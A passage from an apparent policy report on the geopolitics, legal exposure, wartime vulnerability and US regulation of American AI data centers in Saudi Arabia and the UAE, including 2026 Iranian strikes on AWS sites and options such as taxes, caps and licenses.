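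It is therefore unsettled whose law would govern the weights of a model that an American laboratory trained in Saudi Arabia. Marks notes that the kingdom's data protection law has rules on keeping data in the country, but that legislators wrote them for personal data. Copyright may not protect weights, because a computer calculates them, and companies rely mostly on contracts and trade secret law instead. A contract stating that California law decides who owns the weights does not bind a Saudi prosecutor who wants a copy.

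The Saudi government's ability to block an American demand for information about such a model probably depends on who controls the model. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American cloud provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the data are stored. Courts can also order companies to produce their own files. OpenAI would have to obey even if the model were in Riyadh. If Saudi law forbade the disclosure, OpenAI would have to break one country's law or the other's. If Humain had trained the model, there might be no American company to order, and the American government would then have to rely on license conditions or diplomacy.

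### What Washington can do

*How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) argues that the strongest American tool is the threat to cut off future chip licenses, because a data center's chips need replacing every three to five years. The July 2026 rule made this threat slightly harder to carry out in the UAE, because G42 needs no license until April 2027 and the Commerce Department would first have to revoke its exemption.

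Withholding maintenance, spare parts, new drivers and security updates would degrade a cluster over months instead of stopping it at once. When the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2022, American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of the Chinese memory chip maker YMTC within days. But equipment can run for a long time without its maker's support. Russia kept about 400 leased foreign airliners after Western sanctions in 2022, and its airlines flew many of them for years afterward.

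The fastest response would be to order American operators to stop service. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the service within days. Ordering a cutoff in Abu Dhabi would help if the host government had seized a site and wanted to keep running OpenAI's models there, but not if it had already switched off the power.

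### A hypothetical dispute over a 1 GW site

Suppose that in 2029 an American developer is renting a finished 1 GW site in the UAE from G42, which owns the buildings and chips. The UAE threatens to cut power to the site unless Washington approves a delayed shipment of chips. No such threat is publicly known. Losing the site would cut the developer's computing by 2 percent if it has 50 GW in total, or by 20 percent if it has 5 GW.

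The table shows what each side would lose if the UAE carried out the threat. It assumes that the developer normally uses half its computing for customers and half for research and training, and that its capacity outside the Gulf grows by 50 percent a year.

| Period | UAE and G42 | Developer with 2% in the Gulf | Developer with 20% in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | $123 million in rent | 4% of research computing | 40% of research computing |
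| First year | $6.4 billion in rent | About 18 days behind its plans | About 6.5 months behind its plans |
| Next chip generation | No new chips for the site or the other 4 GW | Has to place 1 GW of chips elsewhere, a small part of its total | Has to replace a fifth of its computing |

In the first week, the developer would move customers' requests to its other sites and pause some research to make room. Most customers would notice little, although those whose contracts keep their data in the region could lose service. If the developer had no room elsewhere, it would lose about $460 million in revenue per gigawatt that week, based on an estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Subtracting the rent it would not pay brings the loss to nearly $340 million.

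G42 would need $123 million a week in rent to recover a $30 billion investment over five years and pay for power at the Saudi tariff. About $8 million of that would go to the state utility. A year of lost rent would be less than 1 percent of what Abu Dhabi's wealth funds manage, so the emirate could afford it. But the state utility would still owe payments under its long-term contracts with the power stations it had ordered for the campus.

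By the end of the first year, the developer's size would matter most. A developer with 50 GW would make up the lost capacity with less than three weeks of normal growth at its other sites, while one with 5 GW would need more than six months, during which its competitors would also be growing. OpenAI is closer to the 50 GW developer, because 1 GW is 5 percent of the 20 GW of hardware it has announced. On the same assumptions, it would lose 10 percent of its research computing and fall about six weeks behind.

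The United States would gain an advantage with the next generation of chips. If new chips did twice as much work per kilowatt-hour every two years, a site that kept its original chips for four years would do a quarter of the work that new chips could do with the same power. The other four gigawatts of the campus would have no advanced American chips. By then, even the smaller developer would have had time to build a replacement elsewhere, and the UAE could not make the same threat to it again.

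The developer could refuse and wait if 2 percent of its computing were at risk, but with 20 percent at risk it would probably ask Washington to approve the shipment. The UAE could gain influence over American policy this way without switching anything off. The Biden administration's withdrawn rule would have let an American company put at most 7 percent of its AI computing in any one Gulf state. Losing that 7 percent would reduce the company's research computing by 14 percent and set it back about two months, which would be painful but probably not enough to make it give in.

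A real dispute might also be harder to recognize. The UAE could delay a few permits, or limit the site's power on hot evenings and blame the grid. Washington would struggle to justify a chip ban in response to either.

### The warnings about autocratic hosts

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, warned of this kind of pressure in June 2024, before the current deals existed. In *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the data centers companies were then planning might one day run superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He feared that Gulf rulers would seize the sites "when the AGI race gets hot," or gain influence merely from being able to do so. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) He wanted the sites in the United States or close democratic allies.

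Aschenbrenner said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if Gulf states held 25 percent of the computing power and seized it, the United States would have only three times as much as they did (Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*). At 20 percent the ratio would be four to one, and at 2 percent it would be 49 to one. These ratios hold only if the host could take every site at once and keep them all running. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept that states might pool their chips to build one large model, but expect that combining data centers from different companies "would not be straightforward."

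In May 2025, shortly before President Trump's visit to the Gulf, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued against the Gulf deals themselves in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*. Because chips were scarce, they argued, every chip sold to a Gulf company was one fewer for an American company. They attributed the power shortage largely to regulation and noted that Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway also had plenty of energy. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, by contrast, had growing ties to China and a record of spying on American citizens.

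Selling only to American companies would not remove the danger, in their view. Once one developer used cheap Gulf energy and capital, the others would feel pressure to follow, and the United States would come to depend on the region for AI as it once did for oil. That has not happened so far, since most American developers have put little or nothing there, but the July 2026 rule removed the limits that would have prevented it.

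Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have let American companies build some data centers with partners such as G42, but not their largest or most advanced ones. Emirati companies would have received only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would have stopped investing in China's AI and chip industries and let American officials check how they used the technology.

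A week later they suggested that tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk, while more than about 400,000 H100 equivalents over two years would put a Gulf company on track for frontier-scale data centers. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, at 253,000 H100 equivalents, is below that level, and the full gigawatt, at about 2 million, would be five times it. However, they set the level in 2025, and the largest American clusters have grown since. They also preferred sites for which an American company was ultimately responsible. Stargate UAE only partly fits because its operators are American but its owner is Emirati.

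Another concern is that the host governments could use the computing to repress their own people. Police in Abu Dhabi and Dubai already use AI surveillance systems, Falcon Eye and Oyoon, that draw on thousands of cameras and recognize faces, according to CSIS. Both host states punish political dissent severely. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that, in the longer term, AI could reduce autocrats' need for skilled workers, who may demand rights, and soldiers, who may disobey.

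Today's surveillance does not require a gigawatt campus. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy concede that even tens of thousands of chips would be enough for sophisticated intelligence analysis or nuclear weapons modeling, and that restricting chips in those quantities is impractical because governments can rent them remotely. The July rule lets government agencies, including the military, buy advanced chips without a license, so in the short run it probably helps the Emirati security services more than OpenAI's site does. The campus would matter more if the state could claim part of it for its own models.

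### What ties the Gulf states to Washington

Supporters of the deals answer that the host states depend more on the United States than it does on them. Soliman (2026) argues in *AI, the Gulf, and the US* that Gulf data centers with American chips, cloud software and security rules would spread American standards across the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* makes a similar case, and War on the Rocks adds that whoever builds first in the region sets the standards and creates the dependencies.

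Soliman had already replied to the critics in *Foreign Policy* in July 2025. In a summary from the Middle East Institute, he warns that judging the Gulf states through a "democracy-versus-autocracy framework" would leave a vacuum for China to fill. This warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Gulf depends on American technology. A threat to withhold chips would be much weaker if China could soon replace American suppliers. At present China has few advanced chips to export, so Washington could probably insist on strict terms without losing the Gulf, though Soliman expects the Gulf states to keep China as a slower alternative.

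The Gulf states also rely on American forces and air defenses, more visibly since the Iran war. That reliance gives Washington influence over many issues, but it would be poorly suited to a dispute about a data center, because withdrawing protection would expose the American company's computers to attack along with the rest of the host country.

Gulf investment in the United States may be a better guarantee. If the UAE keeps its promise to match its data centers at home with ones in the United States, cutting off 1 GW in Abu Dhabi could put about $44 billion of Emirati property in Texas at risk. The United States has frozen a government's assets before, including more than $30 billion of Libyan assets in 2011. It would hesitate to do so over a single site because other foreign investors would notice. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also caution that Gulf investment pledges often include projects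 that were already under way, and pledged money is no guarantee until it is invested.

Existing agreements cover security better than continuity of power supply. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, but none of these guarantees that the power will stay on. A tenant would need that guarantee in its lease, with a penalty large enough to deter a state from breaking it.

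Shared data centers tie the United States and the Gulf together in what CSIS calls "asymmetric interdependence." The United States would rely on the Gulf to expand AI quickly, and the Gulf would rely on American technology to diversify its economy. The more computing American companies put in the Gulf, the harder it becomes for any president to stay out of the region's conflicts.

### Taiwan's chip factories

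Brookings calls Taiwan a "useful, if imperfect" comparison for the Gulf. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the United States would struggle to replace them. If American companies concentrated their training clusters in the Gulf, the United States might likewise have to commit itself to defending those clusters.

The comparison with Taiwan fails because data centers are easier to replace than chip factories. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, using know-how that few other companies have. A typical American data center takes about two years to build, and many companies can build one. Losing Taiwan's factories would also stop the supply of new chips to data centers everywhere, while losing a Gulf campus would remove only that campus's computing capacity.

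Aschenbrenner ranks the two the other way around, comparing chipmaking abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and an AGI data center abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there. The weapons comparison could be right for a site with the only copy of an exceptionally capable model, or with most of the computing needed to run it, but it poorly describes a site used to answer customers' questions with a model that also runs in Texas.

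### OPEC

OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, is the more popular comparison in the Gulf. Marks writes that Saudi Arabia wants a platform that would let it shape long-term computing costs as OPEC does for oil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit share of the world's computing would give a country or bloc some of that power, if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. This view has some support from 1973, when Arab producers removed about 7 percent of the world's oil supply and the price roughly quadrupled within months.

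A finished 5 GW campus could approach such a share. AI data centers may draw more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, so the campus would account for just under 5 percent of the total. As with oil, suppliers could not replace that capacity within weeks if it were lost, and rental prices would probably rise.

But withholding computing costs the owner much more than withholding oil. Oil left in the ground can be sold later, perhaps at a higher price. Idle chips lose value as they age, and $30 billion of equipment with a five-year life loses about $115 million a week. A Gulf state can pump its own oil without anyone's permission, but it needs American permission to buy new chips. As CSIS points out, computing depends on chips, software, energy and data centers, so no country can control it by controlling only one of them.

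Marks argues that a landlord in computing has more power than one in oil, because a tenant's data, weights and customer connections are on the landlord's property. This is only partly convincing, because a developer can copy its weights to another country in hours, and a careful one would do so before any dispute began. It can't move the machines, however, so its real protection is spare capacity elsewhere.

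## Attacks on Gulf data centers and the cost of protecting them

Iranian attacks crippled Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026, and Amazon had not restored normal service in either country by mid-November. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, though there are no public reports of a strike on it. Emirati officials are considering air defenses, underground halls and a network of smaller sites in place of most of the 5 GW campus. Even modest protection could cost more than cheap Gulf electricity saves.

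### The attacks on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against the Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, drones hit two facilities in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed close enough to an AWS site in Bahrain to damage it. These were the first confirmed military attacks on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Latitude Media.

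Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, according to Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain strike was deliberate and meant to expose the site's role in American military and intelligence work. The American military runs some of its computing on AWS, but Amazon declined to comment on the claim, and it is unclear whether the strikes affected any military work.

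Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers that can take over from one another. AWS had three zones in the UAE, and the drones badly impaired two of them at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the standard recovery plans. If accidents shut down each zone independently 1 percent of the time, a given pair would be down together only 0.01 percent of the time, but failures aren't independent when an enemy is choosing the targets.

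Amazon's outlook for Bahrain worsened steadily, according to company status notices reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* Amazon first reported a localized power problem and expected repairs to take "many hours." About a day later, it urged customers to copy their data to other regions. On April 2, the Financial Times reported that a second Iranian strike had damaged the Bahrain operation, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (2026). Losing a second zone that month took the whole Bahrain region offline. Amazon suspended billing in both countries and said restoration would take several months.

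On September 15, Amazon stopped trying to recover files that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Most customers had already moved elsewhere or restored their systems from backups. Amazon is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE, but for Bahrain it has promised only an update in early 2027.

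### The threat to Stargate UAE

In early April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 technology companies, including G42, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, as "legitimate targets." Iran then released a video threatening to attack Stargate UAE if the United States struck Iranian power plants, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that Iran promised the site's "complete and utter annihilation" in the video.

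The video included a map of the site, whose location was not public at the time. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack, according to The Straits Times. The base's air defenses may offer the campus some protection, but the base is also one of Iran's main military targets.

The threat was conditional, so Iran was using the campus to deter the United States before the first building opened. A larger campus with more American computing would make such a threat more persuasive. A ceasefire began on April 8, and the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war on June 17.

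The truce collapsed in July after Iranian attacks on ships. The United States reimposed its blockade of Iranian ports, and Iran launched new strikes on countries hosting American forces, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran’s attacks on ships* (2026). Later that month, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the AWS site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. AWS did not confirm the strike on its status page, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). A strike would have had little effect on customers because the Bahrain region had been offline since April.

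In early December there was still no peace agreement. President Trump was relying on the blockade, which he boasted was working "without even using major force," according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Iran called its seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz non-negotiable, and Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Saudi Arabia also faces a threat from the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, who attacked it with drones and missiles in October.

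### How a strike shuts down a data center

Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling the transformers, generators or cooling systems, without hitting the chips. Electricity arrives at a data center at high voltage and passes through transformers and switchgear before reaching the racks. If grid power fails, batteries carry the load for the few minutes it takes backup generators to start. Much of this equipment stands outdoors, as do the units that release the chips' heat.

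A cooling failure leaves operators the least time to react. Each rack at Stargate UAE should draw about 140 kilowatts. If the coolant stopped flowing while the chips kept running, a rack would warm by more than 10 degrees Celsius a minute on average, and the chips would heat up much faster. The chips would automatically slow down and then switch off to prevent damage.

A cluster can therefore lose all its output while nearly all its chips still work. On the earlier assumption of $30 billion per gigawatt over five years, 200 MW of idle equipment wastes $100 million a month. The cause could be one broken transformer that costs several million dollars but takes more than two years to replace. An operator with a spare on site might be able to replace it in weeks.

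AWS reported that the March strikes damaged the structure of its buildings and interrupted their power, and that fighting the fires caused water damage. Water and smoke can ruin equipment far from the point of impact, so technicians have to inspect servers before turning them back on. AWS also had to work with local authorities and check that the buildings were safe for its staff. It has not published how many servers it lost.

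An AI developer would probably lose less data than AWS's customers did. It can keep copies of its model weights in other countries and restart an interrupted training run from the last saved version. But restarting a large run takes another large cluster, which is much harder to find at short notice than storage.

### Fuel, water, shipping and cables

An attack many miles away can also take a data center down. The war did far more visible damage to the Gulf's oil and gas industry than to its data centers. By its fourth week, the war had severely damaged more than 40 oil and gas facilities in nine countries, the head of the International Energy Agency said, according to EnterpriseAM.

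Qatar, which supplies the UAE with gas, suffered some of the worst losses. In early March it stopped producing liquefied natural gas after drones hit its Ras Laffan complex and a power plant at another gas site, TRT World reports. Missiles caused "extensive damage" at Ras Laffan on March 18, and the UAE shut gas facilities the next morning after intercepting missiles, according to Reuters' *Qatar says Iran attacked LNG hub; UAE shuts gas facilities* (2026). *Iran Targets Energy Facilities Across Gulf* (Taha, Saba and colleagues) reports that Qatar's energy chief expected the damage to cut the country's liquefied gas exports by about 17 percent for three to five years.

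A drone also set fire to the UAE's Shah gas field in mid-March and stopped production there, according to Energy Connects' *UAE Gas Field Set Ablaze as Iran Strikes Hit Energy Supplies*. The UAE was still receiving gas from Qatar through the Dolphin pipeline in the fourth week of the war. The undersea pipeline keeps working when tankers can't sail, but its gas comes from plants at Ras Laffan, so an attack there could cut Qatar's exports and Abu Dhabi's power supply at once.

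The war may have made gas cheaper to burn at home for a while, because gas that tankers can't export has little value except as fuel for a country's own power stations. In Saudi Arabia, however, oilfield shutdowns made gas scarcer. Blocked exports also reduce the state revenue that is supposed to pay for the data centers.

The Gulf's power stations seem to have fared better than its gas industry. AWS described damage to power delivery at its own sites and did not mention a failure of the public grid. The UAE is still vulnerable because one site, the Barakah nuclear plant, supplies about a quarter of its electricity. The panels of a 5.2 GW solar plant are harder to disable because they cover roughly 100 square kilometers, but all of the plant's power leaves through a few substations.

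The war also reached water plants. On March 7, Iran accused the United States of bombing a desalination plant on Qeshm Island that served 30 villages, and said the attack set a precedent. The United States and Israel denied responsibility. If an attack cut off desalinated water, a data center cooled by evaporation would have to shut down soon after its tanks ran dry. One with closed-loop cooling could keep running, though its staff and the surrounding city would still need water.

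The Strait of Hormuz affects the construction of data centers more than their daily operation. Chips can arrive by air, but most turbines and large transformers come by sea, and ships bound for Abu Dhabi's main port must pass through the strait. Developers could unload on the UAE's east coast and truck the equipment overland, but this is slow and awkward for a transformer weighing 200 metric tons or more. The strait was dangerous in December but not fully closed. According to CBS News, the American military had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months.

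Humain's site at Oxagon is on the Red Sea, so ships can reach it without passing through Hormuz, but those from Asia usually come through the Bab al-Mandab Strait, off Yemen. Major internet cables follow the same route. CSIS reports that cuts to four cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. AWS did not attribute any of its 2026 outage to cable damage. Cable cuts would slow or interrupt service to distant customers, but service to local customers and training runs could mostly continue.

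### What protection stops and what it costs

The Straits Times reports that officials and companies are discussing protections for the UAE's AI sites, including drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, underground construction, and backup power and cooling. None of these measures protects everything a data center needs.

| Protection | What it can stop | What stays exposed | Main cost |
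|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | One attack disabling the whole project | Each smaller site | More grid connections, fiber and guards |
| Underground halls | Most direct hits on chips | Cooling equipment and power lines at the surface | Excavation and a longer schedule |
| Blast-resistant concrete | Fragments, near misses and some small drones | Outdoor equipment, and halls hit by large missiles | Heavier buildings |
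| Interceptors and jamming | Most incoming drones and missiles | Anything that gets through a large attack | Launchers, crews and a constant supply of interceptors |
| Backup power and cooling | Loss of the grid or of some equipment | Long outages and fuel shortages | Roughly $1 billion per gigawatt for generators, plus fuel |

The UAE's air defenses worked well by military standards. By May 10 they had intercepted 551 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,265 drones. But if they stopped 95 percent of the drones Iran sent, about 120 still got through. Two direct hits were enough to disrupt AWS throughout the country.

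A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while an Iranian attack drone costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. Spending $4 million to save a $3 billion building is still worthwhile, so the greater danger is running out of interceptors. Cheaper interceptor drones and guns help, but a data center campus would compete for them with airports, gas plants and cities. Brookings warns that protective measures may not reliably stop sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones.

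An underground hall protects the most expensive equipment, but it still has to release its heat at the surface. A campus drawing 1 GW gives off almost 1 GW of heat, and removing it requires a large area of fans and coolers that an attacker can see from above. The UAE's mountains are also in the north and northeast, far from much of the planned power supply in Abu Dhabi. Officials are considering mountain sites mainly for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. That seems a better use for them than housing several gigawatts of ordinary AI chips.

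Backup generators would help most in a short outage. Running 1 GW on diesel takes about 6 million liters a day, or around 200 tanker trucks, so a site could keep perhaps a few days' supply. A data center that only needs time to save its work and move customers elsewhere can manage with much less fuel. Spare transformers and pumps, stored away from the ones in use, are probably the best value because they cost little compared with leaving chips idle.

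No public estimate exists for the full cost of protecting the campus. The realistic saving from cheap power is $0.7 billion to $1 billion per gigawatt over five years. Protection would cancel that saving if it added 5 to 7 percent to the $14 billion that Epoch AI estimates for everything except the computing hardware.

The Emirati government could treat air defense as ordinary military spending and leave its cost out of the rent. OpenAI would then still get cheap computing, and the state would be paying another subsidy on top of the cheap power and capital.

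### Breaking up the campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first Iranian attacks, six people told Reuters for its September 11 report. The original plan was for a single campus of 26 square kilometers, but four of the six said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first gigawatt would stay where it was, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and the other four gigawatts would be spread out.

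G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviewed the project's details for security and resilience. OpenAI said it was making good progress. Neither company explicitly denied the redesign. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or how much it would add to the cost and schedule. G42 has since finished the first two buildings. Nobody had proposed moving those buildings, so their completion is consistent with both the reported redesign and the companies' statements.

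Spreading out the sites makes sense militarily. An attack that cut the main power connection to a 5 GW campus could take the whole project offline, while the same attack on one of ten 500 MW sites would remove a tenth of the capacity. But ten sites have ten power connections to defend, and short-range air defenses that cover one campus can't cover the whole country. Dispersal helps most if Iran can manage only a few successful strikes, and less if it can hit every site in one night.

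Splitting up the campus would also give up the scale that helped make the project unusual. A 500 MW site in the UAE would compete more directly with sites in Norway, Canada or Australia, where developers don't have to plan for missile attacks. Each new site would need its own substation, fiber and security staff, and G42 would lose some of the savings from having the same crews build the same design repeatedly.

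Splitting up the campus would harm training more than inference. A signal takes about a millisecond to travel the roughly 200 km from the campus to the UAE's east coast, while signals between chips in the same building can take microseconds. Inference would be little affected because customers' requests can go to any site with a copy of the model. Since the Gulf has mostly attracted inference so far, it may lose fewer customers from the redesign than the original plan for a giant campus would suggest.

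### Insurance and investment after the strikes

Trump's Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, acknowledged in March that the Gulf now carried a "risk premium" because someone might blow up its infrastructure, according to Latitude Media. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so a data center's owner has to buy separate coverage or accept the risk. Neither G42 nor insurers have published what war coverage costs for a Gulf AI campus.

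Even a low annual insurance premium of 0.5 percent would cost $150 million on a $30 billion site, about as much as the realistic electricity saving, and a 1 percent premium would cost $300 million. Private insurers may also be unwilling to cover $30 billion at a single site, which would leave Abu Dhabi to bear most of the risk. A network of smaller sites should be easier to insure.

OpenAI has some financial protection at Stargate UAE because G42 owns most of the property that a strike would destroy. Amazon ran its own data centers in the Gulf and had to replace the damaged equipment. If Stargate UAE were hit, OpenAI would lose the use of the site and the revenue it earned there, and it might still owe rent, depending on the lease.

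Investment has continued. A week after the first strikes, the Canadian asset manager Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion AI partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead. Humain has since borrowed more money and announced more chips. Latitude Media considered further large investments in Gulf data centers highly likely, and noted that the March strikes affected only three of the region's 233 operating sites.

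That figure makes the risk look smaller than it is for an American company. It counts a small server hall the same as a large data center, and it leaves out the second Bahrain strike in April. Iran also chose its targets partly because they were American, so the odds of an attack may be quite different for a French or Chinese operator in the Gulf than for OpenAI.

Others think the war did lasting damage to the region's reputation. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, told Reuters the war was an "economic earthquake" for countries that had marketed themselves as safe havens. By late June, Washington's Gulf allies had lost faith in the American security guarantee, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026). The guarantee was part of the Gulf's appeal to investors, but hosting American forces had drawn attacks as well as deterring them.

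Developers can no longer present the Gulf as a safe location, but they are still building data centers there. Most of the construction since February continues projects that began before the war, and much of the money comes from governments with reasons beyond profit to continue. The decisions of private companies that could build anywhere would better show whether the Gulf still attracts investment. The new American commitments announced since the war began appear small, such as the unnamed customer's 50 MW in Saudi Arabia.

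Amazon can afford to rebuild in the Gulf. It plans to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, including about $18 billion announced for data centers in Louisiana, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS's revenue reached $42.2 billion in the second quarter, when neither of its Gulf regions was working normally. Amazon's decision on whether to restore its Bahrain region to its old size will be better evidence of the commercial risk than another loan from a Gulf state to its own AI company.

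## US policy options on where AI computing is built

On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, eighteen months after he promoted the Gulf deals. Such a tax would apply equally to a chatbot service for Emirati customers and a training run for an unreleased model, although the training run is far riskier. Licenses that limit what a site may run could distinguish between them. Supplying power faster to data centers in the United States would give companies less reason to build abroad.

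### The threat to tax data centers abroad

At a White House news conference, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centers in other countries, then added that they could if they paid a tax. Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that he had not yet told his officials. Trump gave no rate, starting date or legal authority for the tax.

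Trump's one example was a company that wants to build in Finland. He did not name it, but *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google had said in September it would invest €13 billion in four Finnish sites. The White House's official summary, *At Press Briefing, President Trump Touts Historic Wins for Americans* (2026), repeats the remarks, but Stan found no policy in any of that day's releases.

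By early December the administration had announced no further action and had not said publicly whether Gulf projects would be exempt. The tax threat adds policy risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region, according to MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026).

The remarks contradicted the administration's recent policy. Five days earlier, BIS (2026) had described the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology." In July it had let OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies ship chips to the UAE without a license, and a tax would penalize them for doing so. Exempting the Gulf would solve this problem, but it would be strange to tax data centers in Finland, a NATO member, and not those within range of Iranian missiles.

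Trump's stated reason was that "China will take all of them." He could have meant theft or economic competition, but neither reading explains why Finland should be the example.

### A tax or penalty

Bragg (2026) points out in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* that Congress has the constitutional power to impose federal taxes, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask it to act. Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026), so Trump would probably need their votes from January. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Congress could not tax chips as they left an American port, but it could tax a company's foreign data centers or the income from them.

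The president has more freedom with tariffs. In January 2026 he used a trade law to put a 25 percent tariff on certain imported advanced chips, with an exemption for chips going to American data centers. A broader version could raise the cost of chips shipped through the United States to Abu Dhabi, but suppliers could avoid it by shipping directly from factories in Asia.

A small tax would cancel the benefit of cheap Gulf power. On a $30 billion site, a one-time tax of 3 percent would cost $900 million, about as much as the realistic electricity saving over five years. Even a larger tax might not deter a company that is short of time. A 10 percent tax would cost $3 billion, as much as a little over five months of computing is worth at the value used earlier, so a company facing a longer wait at home could still gain by building abroad.

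The tax code already favors American sites. A company can deduct the full cost of chips in the first year if it installs them in the United States, but it has to spread the deduction over about five years if it installs them abroad. For a profitable company with $30 billion of chips, the delay costs roughly $800 million at 7 percent interest. Congress could widen that gap more easily than it could create a new tax.

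Either approach could miss the largest project, Stargate UAE, because G42 is building it and probably owns the chips, while OpenAI only rents them. A tax on American companies that build abroad would fall on Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own sites in the Gulf, but not on OpenAI. Other companies would then have a reason to rent from foreign owners, which would reduce American control of the equipment. To prevent this, the tax would have to apply to rent as well.

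Penalizing firms for building data centers abroad would also affect many data centers that have little to do with frontier AI. It could affect Equinix and Digital Realty, two American companies that operate data centers in many countries, according to Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). Their customers often need computers nearby for time-sensitive work such as processing payments.

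### A cap on chips or on computing abroad

A cap could limit the number of chips a country receives or the share of a company's computing located there. The Biden administration's diffusion rule had both kinds of cap. In addition to the 7 percent limit for any one country such as the UAE, it would have required approved American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States and no more than a quarter outside the United States and its close allies.

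A fixed limit on computing power becomes stricter as chips improve, because a site that was large in 2025 is ordinary by 2028. A limit set as a percentage of a company's total capacity instead becomes looser as the company grows. If OpenAI had 10 GW running when its 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi was finished, the site would be 10 percent of the total and exceed a 7 percent limit. At 15 GW, the site would comply.

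A percentage limit addresses dependence on a host state fairly well but does little to prevent theft, because a spy needs only one copy of a model. The limit would also have to count rented chips, because OpenAI rents the chips it uses in Abu Dhabi and its share there would otherwise be recorded as zero.

Restoring caps has become harder. Morrison Foerster reports that the remote-access rule of November 2026 formally removed most of the diffusion rule, so a later administration could no longer revive the old limits simply by enforcing them.

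### Priority for American chip buyers

Washington could require chipmakers to offer scarce chips to American buyers before exporting them. Republican Senator Jim Banks proposed this in 2025 in the GAIN AI Act, which covered sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Amazon and Microsoft supported it. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and Congress dropped the bill from that year's defense package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Saudi Arabia and the UAE are not under such embargoes, so Congress would have to extend the requirement to cover them.

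Giving American buyers priority for chips would keep more computing in the United States if chips are scarcer than power, as they probably were in late 2026. If power is scarcer, American buyers might claim chips they don't have the electricity to run. The government could prevent some of this by requiring buyers to show that they will have a powered building by the delivery date.

The rule would also need to define "American buyer." If only the company's nationality mattered, OpenAI could buy chips ahead of G42 and still install them in Abu Dhabi. That might improve security, since an American company would own the equipment, but OpenAI would no longer have G42 paying for it.

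### Licenses for particular operators and workloads

A license can depend on who runs a data center, who uses it and what work they do there. BIS already distinguishes between operators. Its new license requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries does not apply to qualifying recipients with American headquarters or parent companies if the exporter reports the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster.

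Rules about workloads are less developed. The diffusion rule would have required a license to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, but the November rule removed that control too. An approved American company apparently now needs neither a chip license nor a weights license to develop an unreleased model in Abu Dhabi.

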